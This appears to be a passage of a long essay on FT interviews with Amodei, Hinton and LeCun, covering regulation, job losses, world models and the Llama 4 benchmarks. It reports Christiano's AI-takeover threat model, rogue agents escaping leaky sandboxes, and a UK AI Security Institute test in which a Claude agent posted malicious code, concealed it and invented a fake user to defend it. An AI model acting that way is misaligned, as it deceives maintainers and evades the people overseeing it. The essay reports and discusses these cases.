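John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, interviewed Amodei for Lunch with the FT. Murad Ahmed, who had interviewed Hassabis in 2015, introduces the interview as a Lunch with the FT in StationLM's *AI Labs* (2026), a transcript of an FT podcast from May. The interview appeared in mid-April, and Zazoom's *Dario Amodei Anthropic* (2026), an Italian news item, had reported on it by the 18th. Lapshin and Kotova of the business site Oninvest give the fullest account in English. Their account is a machine translation that turns Amodei's phrase "big blob of compute" into "Big Computing Coma", so it is more reliable for his arguments than for his exact wording.

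Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers had founded Anthropic as a more safety-minded rival. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had by then caused much of the change in software work that Altman predicted at TED. Its newest model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. Amodei expected Chinese developers and makers of freely available models to match it within six to twelve months. If he was right, each of Altman's frontier models would avoid becoming a commodity for only about a year. Amodei saw no sign of progress slowing. "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*.

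Amodei wanted governments to regulate AI with compulsory tests, as they do cars and planes, which are valuable but can kill people if manufacturers build them badly. This goes well beyond Altman's hope that users would help to set the limits, and it covers people who never use the product. The weak point is Amodei's suggestion that the Frontier Model Forum might write the standards, because AI companies back the forum.

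Thornhill asked whether the alarm about Mythos was marketing, and Amodei laughed. Thornhill thinks it would be a peculiar way to sell a product. His colleague Cristina Criddle is less sure. She says on the podcast that Anthropic's previous model, which was publicly available, could already do many of the same things.

Anthropic had also suffered for its restraint. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk. Thornhill says OpenAI and Google seem to have picked up some of the contracts. This illustrates how little one company's restraint achieves when its rivals will do the work. Altman had no similar sacrifice to point to when Khalaf interviewed him in 2025.

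Amodei's answer to that problem is an agreement that binds everyone. 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* reports that in June 2026, when asked about a pause in AI development, he said "we should be willing to at least try", provided that every relevant company and country joined and that others could verify it. He also said, "I don't trust China at all." The two remarks are compatible, because verification exists for parties who don't trust each other. But Thornhill also found him excited that democracies might use Mythos to help "dissolve" authoritarian regimes. That hope is harder to reconcile with such an agreement, because the Chinese government is unlikely to open its laboratories to inspectors from a country that is trying to dissolve it.

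## Geoffrey Hinton after Google, Yann LeCun on leaving Meta

Geoffrey Hinton is less suspicious of China than Amodei is. When the FT asked him in September 2025 whether he could believe that China wanted to protect all of humanity, he replied, according to Red Hot Cyber, by asking whether anyone could trust the United States or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Hinton, then 77, was close to Gibson's ideal guest. He had retired from Google in 2023, so he had no employer in the industry to embarrass. In 2024 he had won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units.

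Cristina Criddle interviewed Hinton. She later doubted on the FT podcast that Mythos was as new as the alarm about it suggested. Most outlets that repeated Hinton's remarks named neither her nor the column. Red Hot Cyber mentions the lunch but also calls the conversation a panel, so the evidence that this was a Lunch with the FT is weaker than for LeCun's interview.

### Jobs and the capitalist system

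Hinton told the FT that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". He expected mass unemployment and soaring profits that would enrich a small minority and leave most other people worse off. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he added, as quoted by Ma (2025) in *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment*.

Three months earlier, Hinton had explained the reasoning on Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO (transcribed by The Singju Post). His niece answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now a chatbot drafts it, she checks it, and the whole task takes five minutes. If the number of complaints stays the same, the health service needs only a fifth as many people to answer them. Hinton thinks most jobs are like hers rather than like medicine, where patients would happily use five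 times as much care if doctors became five times as productive.

The usual objection is that earlier machines created new work. Hinton himself gave the standard example of bank tellers, many of whom kept their jobs and did more interesting things after cash machines arrived. His answer is that a system able to do all routine intellectual work could also do the new routine work. That seems right if AI gets that far, but it doesn't establish when jobs would disappear. When Fortune reran Ma's article in January 2026, layoffs had not spiked, although recent graduates seemed to be finding fewer openings. A New York Fed survey had found that companies using AI were much more likely to retrain staff than to fire them. Hinton had given the FT no date for the unemployment, so these figures don't yet show that he was wrong.

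Very little of this was new in September. The main change was what he said about capitalism. In June he had said that it had "done very well for us", and that strong regulation should make companies earn their profits from things that are good for people. The remarks that other outlets took from the FT include neither the praise nor the call for regulation, and he sounds much more opposed to capitalism in them than he did on the podcast.

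He was also blunter about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which Altman has proposed as a response to lost jobs. Hinton told the FT that it "won't deal with human dignity", because people value having a job. He had made the same point to Bartlett, but only after calling the payment "a good start" that stops people starving. The two statements are consistent, because the payment can be worth having even if it doesn't restore dignity. Hinton is objecting to the idea that the money is enough.

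### Weapons, China and a number from the gut

Hinton warned the FT that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Particle.news' *In FT Interview, Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Will Drive Job Losses* adds that he compared this to an average person being able to make a nuclear bomb. According to the podcast, he worries about individuals in particular because a government that released a virus would have to fear retaliation and might infect its own people, but these risks would not necessarily stop one person with a grudge.

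Probably the most newsworthy part of the interview is his complaint that the Trump administration was unwilling to regulate AI, while China took the danger more seriously. In June he had told Bartlett that China wouldn't slow down if the US did. In July he gave a keynote address at an AI conference in Shanghai, apparently on his first visit to China. By September he was telling the FT that China took safety seriously, partly because so many of its officials have a technical education. He needn't have changed his mind, since a country can care about safety and still refuse to slow down alone. But as a keynote speaker he probably met mostly people his hosts had chosen, which may have influenced his view.

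Hinton usually estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes people out once superintelligence exists. Particle.news reports that he repeated this estimate to the FT, while Ma only presents it as his long-standing view. He had told Bartlett that he picked a number between two positions he finds extreme. His friend LeCun thinks people will always stay in control, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton says his number is "just gut", so it is useful as a report of how worried he is, but not as a calculated probability.

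He also told the FT that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly", though he had introduced his own forecast about jobs with the words "what's actually going to happen". He may think employers are easier to predict than superintelligence, which would be reasonable, but he doesn't make that distinction in the published quotations.

### Netflix and the rat

Hinton told the FT that he left Google because he was 75, could no longer program as well as he used to, and had a lot of Netflix to catch up on. Since he was leaving anyway, he thought he could talk about the risks of AI. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75, but timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. Many newspapers have wrongly reported that he quit in order to warn the world about AI, though that aim did influence when he left.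 In June 2026 Fortune (2026) still wrote that he "walked out of Google" saying he regretted his life's work.

Hinton's most widely repeated remark may have been about a former girlfriend. She had asked ChatGPT to explain how badly he had behaved and then given him the answer. "I didn't think I had been a rat," he said, and explained that he had met somebody he liked more. Entrepreneur's *77-Year-Old 'Godfather of AI' Says His Girlfriend Dumped Him Via ChatGPT* (2025) led with this, and so did Futurism. The story drew attention as Altman's olive oil had, but Hinton's serious remarks got more coverage than Altman's. Fortune put the capitalism quotation in a headline in September 2025, ran the article again four months later and returned to the quotation in June.

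In November 2026 Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures, three evenings of talks in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. On the podcast in 2025 he had guessed it was ten to twenty years away, and he seems to have given no new figure in Toronto. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

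Hinton compared a person overseeing a superintelligence to a five-year-old overseeing an extremely tough adult, and said there were few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. On the podcast he had named one, a baby who gets its way because its mother can't bear the sound of it crying. He wants researchers to find something that would work similarly on AI, so that it never wants to take over, but he isn't sure that they can.

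### LeCun is not worried

LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio. LeCun is now the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI, so it is strange that his lunch with Melissa Heikkilä, published on 2 January 2026, barely touches on risk.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) is a Fortune interview conducted over tea in New York. LeCun blames that year's incidents with rogue agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, on bad engineering. He says the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He calls Amodei "deluded". He also thinks that warning people AI could kill them all is the worst marketing campaign imaginable, so he would presumably agree with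 Thornhill that Anthropic's alarm about Mythos was a peculiar way to sell it.

Better sandboxes would clearly help, but Christiano described a case in Toronto that doesn't fit LeCun's account very well. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and invented a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. In one sense the agent was doing what it had been asked, because it was still working on the task, but nobody had asked it to invent a user. Hinton worries about this gap between the task people set and the behaviour they get.

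### What LeCun thinks language leaves out

LeCun's confidence probably also comes partly from his low opinion of LLMs. His technical case against them, as he put it to Heikkilä and others, begins with learning. As a student in Paris in the 1980s, he read a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that people have an inbuilt capacity for language, and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that most of it was learnt. LeCun decided that Chomsky couldn't possibly be right, because "we learn everything". *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), a post on the blog Language Log, quotes the passage and argues that LeCun misunderstood Chomsky. Whoever is right about Chomsky, LeCun's view of learning doesn't count against LLMs, since they learn nearly everything too.

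His next argument, that language alone is too narrow to learn from, does count against them. People write down only a small part of what they know about the world, and a toddler who has never read anything knows that a dropped cup falls. He also argues that we overrate machines that speak fluently because we associate fluency with intelligence. "AI sucks," he told an audience in April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said today's systems "fool us into thinking they are smart".

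LeCun concludes that human-level intelligence needs a world model, a system that learns how the physical world behaves so that it can predict the results of an action. A machine with a good world model could plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before trying any of them.

LeCun wants world models to make predictions in an "abstract space, ignoring the details you can't predict", as he told MIT Technology Review in a passage quoted by rbanffy (2026) in *Yann LeCun's new venture is a contrarian bet against large language models*. He thinks that training a program to predict the next frame of a video, an obvious way to build a world model, fails because most details are unpredictable. No program can work out where every leaf on a windy tree will be a second from now, and trying to do so wastes effort.

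V-JEPA, a system developed under LeCun at Meta, does this with video. In training, the program hides part of a clip. One neural network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another, the predictor, uses those numbers to guess the summary of the hidden part. The program compares the guess with a summary of the real footage made by a slowly updated copy of the encoder, then adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference. It never has to draw the missing details, such as leaves. If the encoder gave every clip the same summary, every guess would be perfect but the system would learn nothing. Using a slowly updated copy is one way to avoid this.

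Meta reported in June 2025 that a later version, with about 62 hours of robot recordings added to its training, let robot arms pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories absent from its training data. This is evidence that the idea works on simple tasks, though the system is still far less capable than a toddler. LeCun told Heikkilä to expect "baby" versions of his systems within 12 months.

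### The Llama 4 benchmarks

The most quoted part of the lunch was about Meta. The FT had broken the news of LeCun's departure in November 2025, and he told Heikkilä that the results for Llama 4, the LLM Meta released in April 2025, had been "fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests by which companies compare AI systems. If one version is good at conversation and another at programming, and a company publishes the best score of each under a single name, customers will think one model is good at both when no such model exists.

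Outsiders already suspected something like this. In April 2025 Meta admitted that the version of Llama 4 ranked near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard was experimental and differed from the model the public could download. A Meta executive denied at the time that the company had trained its models on the test questions, a worse offence that LeCun doesn't allege. His remark matters because he was Meta's chief AI scientist, but he ran research and a separate group built Llama 4, so it isn't clear how much he saw for himself.

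According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta then invested billions in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. LeCun, who was 65, now reported to Wang. He said Wang learns fast but is inexperienced, with no background in research and no knowledge of what attracts researchers or drives them away. No public reply to the interview from Wang or Meta has turned up. LeCun's complaint is plausible, but he was also raising money for a company built on the idea that Wang's laboratory was working on the wrong thing.

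### Is the LLM a dead end?

LeCun told Heikkilä that LLMs are a dead end for superintelligence. Weeks later he told the New York Times that LLMs can get only so powerful, and that the industry would hit the limit after spending hundreds of billions of dollars. *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) excerpts that report. He was still making this argument in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Altman, by contrast, was betting OpenAI on LLMs.

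The best evidence against LeCun comes from mathematics and computer science. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, a computer has to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but theorists widely believed that the exponent would always be at least some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved this with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and Anthropic posted its own disproof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 2^o(n) means that the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm with no human input.

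LeCun could accept this result and keep his claim. A mathematical problem can be stated completely in symbols, and a computer can check a proposed proof, so the model needs no experience of cups or leaves. Still, it is harder to call a system a dead end when it has overturned a central belief of theoretical computer science. The system might also help invent whatever LeCun thinks should replace it, and then its own limits would matter less.

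*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, gives LeCun's view more support. Its 544 questions are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try, but only 86% on average when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This is roughly the weakness LeCun would predict in systems that learned mainly from language.

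But Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so weak spots were bound to show up. Misreading a picture is also different from failing to understand what happens when somebody pushes a cup off a table. The fault may lie in the component that converts images into a form the model can use, and engineers could improve that without abandoning LLMs.

The term "LLM" is also ambiguous. The leading models now train on images as well as text, and on tasks that reward them for success. If LeCun means only systems that predict text, he may well be right, but the big laboratories have already moved beyond those. If he also means everything the laboratories have built on top of them, his claim is much bolder and the 3-SAT result counts for more against it. A fairer test would give an LLM-based agent and one of LeCun's systems the same experience of an unfamiliar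 physical task and see which learned it better.

### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), the company where LeCun is executive chairman, can't yet be put to that test in public. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03bn, and reports that in late May researchers in LeCun's circle released papers supporting the theory behind JEPA. The same papers found that current models "stay brittle". In July a speaker from AMI told a machine-learning conference that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate video, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026). AMI has not yet released a product that supports this argument.

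ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes other computer scientists who, frustrated with LLMs, have also turned to world models. But their companies reveal little. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a September TechCrunch article, gives AMI as its main example. Outsiders would like to see AMI's benchmarks after LeCun's comments about Llama 4.

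If AMI succeeds, LeCun will also have to address fears about superintelligence, which his lunch left out. He can dismiss them today partly because he thinks his rivals can't build it, but that argument wouldn't apply to a machine of his own that understood the physical world and planned its actions. Hinton says LeCun's answer is to build such machines to be obedient, and Hinton doesn't think anyone knows how. The 12 months LeCun gave himself for the baby versions end in January 2027.
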